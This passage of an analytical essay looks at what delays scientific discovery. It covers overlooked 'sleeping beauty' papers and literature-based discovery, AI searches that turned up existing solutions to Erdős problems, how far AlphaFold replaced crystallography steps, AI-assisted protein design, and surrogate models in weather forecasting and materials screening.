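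Other sleeping beauties were early. William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for graphite oxide in 1958, and its citations took off in 2007, three years after physicists isolated graphene and created a new use for graphite oxide. The recipe was ready when people needed it, so the 49-year wait may have been what critical path analysis calls slack, time that delays nothing else.

Eleven of the 15 papers with the highest scores awoke between 1997 and 2007. It would be odd for so many unrelated ideas from 1901 to 1958 to become useful in the same decade. The growth of the literature probably explains some of the clustering, because more papers contain more references and B is not adjusted for that growth. Online access may also have contributed.

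Still, many awakenings seem to happen when researchers in another field discover a paper. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

Inventors seem particularly interested in these papers. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) covers papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten.

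| Field | Sleeping beauties | Share cited in patents | Average years from publication to first patent citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 389 | 16% | 13.7 |
| Chemistry | 265 | 23% | 12.4 |
| Engineering and computer science | 367 | 29% | 11.8 |

Patents cite only about 4 per cent of all papers. Comparing sleeping beauties with all papers is somewhat unfair, because every sleeping beauty in the sample eventually collected at least 50 citations, and patents tend to cite papers that scientists also cite heavily. A fairer test would compare sleeping beauties with papers that collected as many citations without a delay.

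Van Raan also found that the time between a paper's publication and its citation in a patent was about five years shorter for papers from the early 1990s than for those from the early 1980s. Part of this difference may be an artifact, because a patent citation made 25 years after a 1994 paper could not yet have been counted. But van Raan and Winnink found that a growing share of medical sleeping beauties were cited in patents before scientists began citing them, so companies were already using some results that looked dormant.

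Some sleeping beauties may be products of luck. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury simulate a model in which authors copy references only from the previous year's papers, so each citation can lead to more the next year. A paper that is barely cited for a decade can suddenly take off, and its citation history looks just like that of a discovery that was ahead of its time.

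But in this model, a paper that goes uncited for a year is never cited again, so the model can't produce the example with ten years without citations and a B of 90. Ke and colleagues instead shuffled the citations between physics papers while ensuring that each paper still cited only earlier ones. The highest B fell to 30, whereas one real physics paper had a B of 1,722. Chance therefore explains mild delays better than extreme ones.

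### Conclusions that nobody had drawn

Sometimes each half of an argument is well known in its own field, but nobody has read both. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found an example in 1986. Patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold, tend to have thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Separate articles that didn't mention Raynaud's reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, the two sets of findings implied that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but apparently nobody had suggested it.

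*EpiphaNet*, an article about a later search tool, describes the general method, which is to look for a link between A and C when one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C. In "open" discovery, the search starts from A alone and produces candidates for C. In "closed" discovery, someone already suspects a particular C and looks for the B that connects it to A.

Doctors in Albany, New York, soon tested fish oil on 32 patients, with olive oil as the placebo. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks of fish oil, the median time before an attack began rose from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients with no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

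Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented this as support for the method. The support is modest because the trial was small. The doctors also emphasised a different reason, that fish oil helps blood vessels cope with a reduced blood supply, so they may have reached the idea in another way.

Connecting papers in this way also produces far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program ranked candidates by the number of shared connections, and 1,512th with a more sophisticated measure. The Albany trial lasted 17 weeks, so testing the first 1,025 candidates one after another in similar trials would take about 335 years. The trials don't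 depend on each other, so doctors could run them all at once, but they would need nearly 33,000 patients. Better judgement about which candidates to test would save far more time than a longer list.

### The time it takes to learn a field

People can't use even a well-known result until they understand it, and the rising ages of prize-winning scientists suggested that learning a field takes longer than it used to. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, examines how innovators respond. They can study for longer or learn a narrower area, but either choice reduces what each person can do alone. In a large dataset on inventors, age at first invention, specialisation and team size all rose over time.

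Jones compared fields and found that inventors in areas with more accumulated knowledge were more specialised and worked more in teams, but made their first inventions at about the same age as inventors in other fields. They seem to have coped with the extra knowledge mainly by dividing it up.

If training takes ten years of a 40-year career instead of five, each person has 30 years for research instead of 35, and the field needs about a sixth more people to do the same work. But this doesn't add five years to every step in a chain of discoveries, because some researchers have always finished training already and only need to learn the latest result before taking the next step. The delay is longer when a step needs knowledge from fields that nobody has combined before, because someone must then learn a second field or find the right colleague.

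### What AI can find in old papers

Mathematics is an unusually clear test of whether AI can find overlooked results, because a paper either solves a problem or doesn't. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, where "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but as Smithsonian magazine explains, it had found solutions already in print.

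Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the searches, explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) why people had missed existing solutions to Erdős problems. One problem came from a 100-page paper that about 700 others cite. Another was solved by a 1984 paper that proved something more general in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. A third, from 1958, was solved by 1961, but the solution was a brief remark between two theorems and relied on an earlier paper in German. Mathematicians usually search by following references or guessing search terms, but Sawhney and Sellke could give GPT-5 the problem itself. According to Scientific American, AI tools later helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through this kind of search.

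AI can also make connections like Swanson's. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a convex set with a limited number of points and asked GPT-5 for related work. After eight minutes, it pointed them to a paper from 2000 on decisions with several competing goals. The paper looked unrelated, but its proof contained a version of the same idea. They used the connection to extend their theorem.

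AI can also reduce the burden of learning. Timothy Gowers asked GPT-5 whether a set of functions had a property he needed. In 22 seconds it produced a proof based on a lemma he had never heard of, and he estimates that this saved him one to three hours. A student then pointed out that Gowers's conditions were too restrictive for the project, so knowing what to ask still mattered.

How much these searches speed up a chain of discoveries depends on whether anyone was waiting for the result. Most of the Erdős problems probably had nobody waiting for a solution. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 problems listed as open in December 2025.

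| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Proposed solutions that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 |

Solutions to the other eight of the 13 problems were already in the literature. One was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to realise that they had answered Erdős's question. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao similarly warns that many Erdős problems have never had serious attention, so a problem can stay on the list for fifty years without many people having tried to solve it.

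The gain from searching old papers is also partly one-off. Once AI has found the overlooked solutions, the remaining problems need new mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, counted 652 problems still open in August 2026. AI has since produced important new proofs too, but those remove the delay in solving a problem rather than the delay in noticing an existing solution.

### Delays that better search does not remove

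Searching the literature can't supply a missing prerequisite. If an AI system had read everything published by 1944, it could have connected Avery's result to the belief that DNA was a monotonous repetition of the same units, and suggested measuring the proportions of those units. Chargaff would still have had to make the measurements, but the suggestion might have saved several years if it had led more chemists to start at once.

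People also have to trust what the search finds. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was checking whether each solution was already published and whether it answered the right question. During this step, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. A computer-checked proof can establish that an argument is correct, but not that it is new or that the problem is stated as Erdős meant it.

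AI can produce a known result without revealing that it is known. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof, which they thought was new. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper in response to a fresh query, so they could have found it at the start by asking for earlier work.

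Outside mathematics, checking a result often requires another experiment. Reading alone could not have shown whether fish oil helped Raynaud's patients or whether injections could transfer memories. After a result is confirmed, companies and doctors still have to decide to use it. They may need new equipment, permission from regulators or a reason to abandon what already works. Better search can shorten the 12 to 14 years that sleeping beauties took to reach a patent only to the extent that the delay came from inventors not knowing about the papers.

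Suppose AI made each step of the 39-year chain ten times faster but did not shorten the one-year lags. The chain would take 21 years, 19 of them lag. If half of each lag was spent finding and understanding earlier work, and AI removed that half as well, the chain would take 11.5 years. To get much below that, people would have to test, trust and adopt results faster too.

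## AlphaFold and the experimental steps it replaced

Researchers can skip an experiment if a computer reliably predicts its result. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, made this possible for much of structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Finding that shape used to take a series of laboratory steps, and most proteins failed at one of them.

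### From gene to crystal structure

The main laboratory method has been X-ray crystallography. Researchers put the gene for a protein into bacteria or other cells, which then make the protein. The researchers purify the protein, grow crystals of it and fire X-rays at them. The crystals scatter the X-rays into a pattern of spots, from which the researchers calculate where the atoms are.

Stacy, Begley and colleagues (2011), in *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets*, counted how many proteins got through each step at a Seattle centre that studies disease-causing organisms. *Rapid Countermeasure Discovery against Francisella tularensis Based on a Metabolic Network Reconstruction* describes a fast case in which 20 of 24 bacterial proteins were ready for crystal trials within four days. Crystals usually take less than a month to grow, though some take six months or a year, according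 to *Current methods in structural proteomics and its applications in biological sciences*. With a powerful X-ray source and robots, researchers can collect more than 100 data sets a day, according to *Anaerobic crystallization of proteins*.

| Step | Typical time | Proteins that got through | Share of those that reached the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the gene | Not given | 4,178 | Not given |
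| Express the protein in soluble form | Four days in a fast case, including purification | 2,376 | 57% |
| Purify it | Included above | 1,483 | 62% |
| Crystallise it | Usually under a month | 726 | 49% |
| Get a good diffraction pattern | Less than a day | About 360 | 50% |
| Solve the phases and build a model | Depends on whether it needs another experiment | 226 | About two thirds |

The centre obtained crystal structures for about 5 per cent of the proteins, which slightly understates its success rate because it was still working on some of them. The paper *Naegleria fowleri* reports that the centre later managed 11 per cent with proteins from a brain-infecting amoeba. The steps have to be done in order for each protein. A centre can work on thousands of proteins at once, but that is little help to someone who needs the structure of one particular protein that won't crystallise.

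The last step is difficult because of the "phase problem". Each spot corresponds to a wave, and adding the waves together produces a map of the electrons in the crystal. The sum depends on how strong each wave is and on its phase, which is where its peaks fall. The detector records only the strength. If the structure of a similar protein is already known, researchers can use it as a first guess to calculate approximate phases, a method called molecular replacement. Otherwise they need another experiment, which often means making new crystals that contain heavier atoms.

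### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts from a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. It lines these up so that each column corresponds to one position in the protein. If position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, but both charges have switched in some species, the two positions probably touch, because a change in only one would have broken the attraction between them. Many such clues together limit how the chain can fold.

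Other groups were already using such correlations in the 2010s. AlphaFold 2 interprets them with a neural network trained on known structures. The network keeps two tables, one relating each position to the related sequences and one relating each position to every other position, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. A final module turns the result into a three-dimensional shape and refines it over several rounds. In an example from DeepMind, the first round produced roughly the right shape but with many physically impossible bond angles, nearly all of which were gone by the eighth round.

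The program also estimates its own accuracy. Each amino acid gets a score from 0 to 100, the pLDDT, for how well its distances to nearby atoms should match the real ones. Scores above 90 mean very high confidence, and those below 70 mean low confidence. A second measure, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far out of place one amino acid would be if the predicted and real structures were lined up at another. If two halves of a protein both have a high pLDDT but the predicted error between them is large, each half is probably right, but the angle between them is uncertain.

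### The 2020 contest and the database

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Experimenters hold back structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and the entrants predict them without seeing the answers. The main score averages four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart. A prediction with 75 per cent of its amino acids within 1 Å, 95 per cent within 2 Å, 99 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score about 92.

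The best methods scored about 40 on the hardest proteins in 2016. The first AlphaFold had a median of 59 on such proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87 in 2020. Its median for all proteins that year was 92.4. The organisers also asked four laboratories that were stuck on difficult structures to try its predictions, and all four could then solve them. One of the structures was that of a membrane protein that researchers had studied for ten years.

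DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, whereas experimenters had solved about 170,000 structures in the previous 60 years. But in the predictions for human proteins, only 36 per cent of amino acids have a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90 out of 100, and 42 per cent are below 70. Many of the low-scoring stretches have no fixed shape, so an experiment might not reveal one either.

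### How well the predictions match experiments

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with 102 electron density maps from crystals. They made the maps without using the published structures, so the maps were a fairly independent check on both the predictions and those structures. The published structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and the predictions 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match.

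Some of the gap arises when a prediction has the right details but is slightly bent overall. When Terwilliger and colleagues bent each prediction to fit the published structure better, the average rose to 0.67. They also checked how much the same protein's shape differs between two crystals, since proteins are flexible and a crystal can squeeze them.

| Amino acids compared | Typical difference in position | Share that differ by more than 2 Å |
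|---|---|---|
| Predicted with pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Predicted with pLDDT of 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Predicted with pLDDT of 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Predicted with pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| In two different crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differ from a crystal structure about twice as much as two crystal structures of the same protein differ from each other. The confidence scores are still useful because errors rise steadily as the scores fall.

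Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from a protein's backbone, strongly affect what the protein binds. At least 7 per cent of the side chains that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence clearly conflicted with the maps. The error rate was the same for amino acids that the original researchers had thought important enough to discuss in their papers.

This is strong evidence against treating a prediction as a finished structure. If anything, the test favoured AlphaFold, because Terwilliger and colleagues started from its predictions when making the maps. But a difference of 1 Å matters much less for identifying a protein's family than for fitting a drug into a pocket. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out drugs, metal ions and anything else attached to the protein. AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, can include many of these, so part of the comparison is out of date.

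### Which steps are left

For a biologist who needs only the general shape of a protein, a high-confidence prediction replaces all the laboratory steps. This cuts the wait from weeks or years to the time it takes to look up a file.

When researchers still need an experimental structure, the prediction can often solve the phase problem. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 215 structures for which the original researchers had done a special phasing experiment, usually a sign that they expected molecular replacement to fail. Terwilliger and colleagues ignored the phasing information and used AlphaFold's prediction as the first guess. They calculated an electron density map, corrected the model to fit it, and used the corrected model as input for AlphaFold's next prediction. This worked for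 187 of the 215 structures, or 87 per cent. In the failures, AlphaFold had assigned high confidence to only about half of the amino acids on average, compared with 90 per cent in the successes.

If making, crystallising and measuring a protein takes 35 days, and a phasing experiment means repeating all of that, a good prediction cuts the total from 70 days to 35. But most projects had less to gain, because about 80 per cent of recent crystal structures already relied on molecular replacement. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, reports that the predictions have also rescued some projects in which every known structure had failed as a first guess.

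Using predicted models to solve phases more reliably doesn't help with proteins that fail earlier. At the Seattle centre, about 360 proteins gave good diffraction patterns. If all of them had led to structures, the overall success rate would have risen from 5 to about 9 per cent. The other 91 per cent had dropped out or were still waiting at an earlier step. AlphaFold can help a little with these steps, because its error estimates show where a protein divides into compact parts. Researchers can use this to shorten the protein, which sometimes makes it easier to crystallise. Cryo-electron microscopy doesn't need crystals, but researchers still have to make and purify the protein.

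Many steps in drug discovery remain even when a protein's structure is known. A predicted structure can suggest where a molecule might bind, but chemists still have to make the molecule, and doctors still have to test whether it is safe and effective. Finding a protein's structure was not one of the main steps that led to the cancer drug ipilimumab, so AlphaFold would probably have saved little time in the drug's development. AlphaFold should help more where chemists know which protein to target but not its shape.

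### The long chain behind the shortcut

AlphaFold let later researchers obtain a protein structure in fewer steps, but it could not have been built much earlier. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. It also needed large collections of gene sequences, one of which covered 2.2 billion proteins, and recent advances in neural networks. *The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology* describes AlphaFold as the culmination of several decades of effort.

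Most of the work on the archive happened in parallel. The Seattle centre was adding about two structures a week in 2011, and at that rate it would have needed some 1,600 years to produce the 170,000 that many laboratories produced in 60. AlphaFold would surely have worked without any particular structure. It needed a large enough collection, which more laboratories could have assembled sooner. More laboratories could not have sped up the invention of better X-ray sources or gene cloning in the same way, because those inventions had prerequisites of their own.

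CASP was probably not a strict prerequisite either, but it showed which methods worked on proteins whose structures predictors had not seen. It depends on funding and on experimenters continuing to solve new structures. When the US National Institutes of Health did not renew its grant in 2025, Google DeepMind provided interim funding.

Few other fields have an archive as large and consistent as the one for protein structures. Two crystals of the same protein usually give nearly the same structure. Data on whether two proteins bind to each other are harder to standardize, because laboratories measure binding differently and use different thresholds for it. The collections are also far smaller. One public set contains 3,532 designed proteins, of which 391 bound their targets.

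The early steps of crystallography might be a better candidate. The Protein Data Bank holds only successes, but Stacy and colleagues describe separate databases where their centre reported every protein's progress and the methods used. Such records could help train a program to predict which proteins will express or crystallise. Such prediction seems difficult so far. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 adjusted the recipe for making one protein in an automated laboratory. When the researchers tried twelve other proteins, they could detect only six.

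How soon a field could build a comparable archive depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose it needs 170,000 examples and each takes one laboratory a month. The total is about 14,000 laboratory-years, so 1,000 laboratories would need 14 years and 14,000 would need one. If each example is a ten-year study of ageing, even 170,000 laboratories, one per example, would need ten years. The same limit applies to learned models in other sciences, which also need experiments or simulations to learn from.

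### Designing new proteins

By 2026 several freely available programs could predict how proteins fit together, and some were better than AlphaFold 3 at picking out designs that would bind. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) compared them on the set of 3,532 designs. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, the best single newer program 0.62, and a combination of three 0.66, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one roughly 0.1. The newer programs had five attempts at each design and AlphaFold 3 had three, which may explain some of the difference.

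Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then had the company's Claude models design small proteins to bind 16 targets. Without human input, Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran the design programs and ranked the results. Each session lasted one or two days. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins, and 354 of 1,320 (27 per cent) bound. Among Claude's first choices for each target, 49 per cent bound.

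The laboratory work still had familiar problems. One target clumped during the tests, so another 120 designs gave no usable result. Some designed proteins failed to express. Nobody determined the structure of any design attached to its target, so the tests show that many of the proteins bind, but not that they bind as Claude intended.

OpenAI tested a more general ability in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), which describes models that design protein shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For the small binding proteins, specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which ones to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of these proteins, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported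 19 per cent. Neither that figure nor Claude's 27 per cent is a fair comparison, because the targets were different and Claude used specialised programs throughout.

The models did better at changing proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 versions bound.

A low success rate need not cause much delay, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design binds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

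1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Skipping the tests is much riskier. If a researcher builds a second design on the first and a third on the second without checking any of them, the probability that all three work is p³.

| Designs | Share that bound | Number to test for about a 95% chance of a success | Chance that three in a row all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small proteins | 11% | 26 | 0.1% |
| All of Claude's | 27% | 10 | 2% |
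| Claude's first choices | 49% | 5 | 12% |
| OpenAI's redesigned nanobodies | 70% | 3 | 34% |

Raising the success rate from 11 to 27 per cent therefore saves money but little time, since 26 designs fit easily into one round of tests. Predictions would have to be right nearly every time to make that round unnecessary. Mathematicians can build on an unproved lemma because they usually have good reason to believe it, but a design with a 27 per cent chance of working is much riskier to build on.

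The averages also hide large differences between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successes against one of OpenAI's five targets and only one against another. If OpenAI tested equal numbers against each, a researcher who needed a protein for the hardest target would have to test about 190 designs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A lab with enough equipment could still test them all in one round. A protein that binds may still attach to the wrong things, fall apart, have no useful effect or prove unsafe. The tests for these problems are harder to combine, because there is little point in running a long safety study on a protein before knowing that it binds.

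## Simulation and learned models in place of physical experiments

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from the results of earlier experiments. Scientists can also avoid an experiment by calculating its result from known equations, or by training a fast model on such calculations. The choice of method affects where errors come from and how many slow steps remain.

A simulation applies equations that scientists already trust. Weather centres divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it in steps of a few minutes. Chemists estimate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the equations of quantum mechanics. A simulation can describe a storm or a crystal unlike any on record, but it may be slow, and its equations and approximations limit its accuracy.

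A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation or an experiment. According to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), surrogates often reduce the computation a simulation requires by several orders of magnitude. When a surrogate is trained on simulations, the number of examples is limited only by computing power, but the surrogate also reproduces the simulation's errors. Training on measurements doesn't require equations for the system, but each example requires an experiment. AI weather models learn from both sources, because their training records combine past observations with a physics-based model's estimates for the gaps between them.

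### The screening loop

*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the usual stages of building a surrogate. With a physical test at the end, the process looks like this:

1. Choose a first set of inputs, such as crystals or drug molecules.
2. Run the slow simulation or experiment on them.
3. Fit the surrogate to the results.
4. Estimate how uncertain its predictions are, for example by training several copies and seeing how much they disagree.
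5. Choose new inputs that look promising or that the surrogate is unsure about, and go back to step 2.
6. Once the predictions are good enough, make and measure the best candidates.

Choosing inputs this way is called active learning. If the slow source gives noisy results, repeating an old input can be more useful than trying a new one. *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026) examines this trade-off.

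Suppose chemists have 10,000 candidate materials, and testing each one takes a laboratory a month. If an existing surrogate model narrows the list to 50, the work falls from 10,000 laboratory-months to 50. The number of sequential rounds stays at one, because no candidate's test had to wait for another's. If there is no surrogate yet, the chemists have to build one, which adds rounds.

| Laboratories | Test all 10,000 | Test the 50 picked by an existing surrogate | Train a surrogate on five rounds of 50 tests, then test 50 more |
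|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 500 | 20 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |

The method in the last column requires only 3 per cent as many tests as the one in the first, but with 10,000 laboratories it takes six times as long. Nobody has 10,000 laboratories for such a job, so in practice screening saves a lot of time. Training on day-long simulations instead of month-long tests would cut the six months to about five weeks.

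Screening also rejects some good candidates. If 100 of the 10,000 would work and the 50 picked by the surrogate include only 20 of them, the chemists miss the other 80. That hardly matters if any working material will do, but it could matter a lot if one of the 80 is far better than the rest.

A surrogate reduces the number of successive rounds only if people start the next step from its prediction instead of waiting for the test.

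### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting suits learned models unusually well. Developers have decades of global data to train on, and they can test a new model on past years immediately instead of waiting for new weather.

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts (an ensemble), beat the centre's own ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures. Such models run in minutes on one graphics processor, while the physics-based forecasts need a supercomputer.

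Average accuracy over ordinary days reveals little about how well a model forecasts unprecedented weather. One study in the review looked at places where the temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 broke every record in the training data. GraphCast and two other AI models did worse than the physics-based forecast on these records at nearly all forecast lengths, and they generally underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much.

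Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models it tested produce a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90 per cent chance of 35°C and a 10 per cent chance of a record 41°C, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is 35.6°C, so the model doesn't predict the record even if it has the probabilities right.

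Wessel and colleagues therefore compared AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, using record heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the record temperatures were hotter than any forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the better of two AI systems, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

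This is good evidence that learned models can forecast record heat, though it covers only one year and one kind of extreme. Physics-based models are still usually better at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones, according to Messori and colleagues, and combinations of the two approaches often work best. Supplying a detailed physics-based model with large-scale conditions from an AI model extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain in the July 2023 floods in northern China from 3 to 8.5 days ahead.

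Forecasts that need little compute also make new kinds of study possible. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes 7,424 AI simulations of how hot that summer could have been. On 30 per cent of the world's land, the worst simulated heat exceeded what statisticians would extrapolate from smaller physics-based ensembles. However, researchers can't check these simulated summers against observations because they are hypothetical.

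AI weather models mostly replace simulations rather than physical measurements. Most still start from a physics-based analysis of the latest observations, so forecasters need as many satellites and weather stations as before.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

GNoME, another Google DeepMind project, used the screening loop to look for new stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues started with neural networks trained on about 69,000 materials. They generated more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals, used the networks to pick the promising ones, and checked those with DFT. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

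Over six rounds, the share of the networks' picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials, and 381,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with each other.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with DFT, not success in a laboratory. Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures, but this doesn't give a laboratory success rate because nobody knows how many of the others they had tried to make. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the predicted compounds were at once new, credible and useful.

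Many of the predictions are also far from anything chemists have made. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 crystals from GNoME's public release. Only 3.6 per cent used a combination of elements found in any compound added since 1980 to the main database of experimental crystals. The public release is a selection from the full set, which may be less unusual.

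### The A-Lab and the dispute over new compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make compounds DFT predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the product with X-rays, and other software identified what they had made. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system used the reactions it had already observed to choose another recipe.

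In 17 days the laboratory tried 353 recipes and, by the corrected count, made 36 of 57 targets. Only 30 per cent of the recipes worked. The feedback loop improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all. For 11 of the 17 targets it clearly failed to make, the reactions were too slow. People later made two of these by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures.

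The original paper reported 41 new compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. Their main objection concerned disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Disorder is common in real crystals, but DFT databases give every element its own fixed positions. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the compounds were probably known disordered materials. Ordered and disordered crystals can produce much the same X-ray pattern, especially if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons.

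In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) confirmed 36 of the successes, classed four as inconclusive and removed one that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues would not count it as the predicted compound. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can run this kind of chemistry quickly, but not that they discovered dozens of materials.

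Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or close to it. Four formed previously unreported ordered structures, and only three of those matched the structure a database had predicted to be the stable one. Ten targets came out disordered. Some of the compounds that failed to form might form by another method, since the team tried only melting.

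Other groups' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that one group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single well-understood chemical family, while another made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) reports making 7 of 16 compounds in three days, but other chemists had already reported six of the seven.

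A second model, which estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered, could have prevented some of the wasted tests. It gave a probability above 50 per cent to nine of the ten targets that came out disordered, and about 20 per cent or less to all six that formed a predicted stable structure. Several targets with low probabilities of disorder failed in other ways, so the model is better at ruling out bad candidates than at identifying good ones.

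### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or to a change in its genes. In the corresponding physical experiment, biologists turn one or two genes up or down and measure the activity of thousands of others.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on such data. In one experiment, biologists had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple alternative just adds the two separate effects:

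predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − activity in untreated cells.

If gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and gene B raises it by 1, the predicted rise from both is 3. Adding the effects this way gave smaller errors than all seven models did.

Addition can't predict effects that differ from the sum, which are a large part of what biologists would want from such a model. About 4 per cent of the measured effects clearly differed, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding these than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells.

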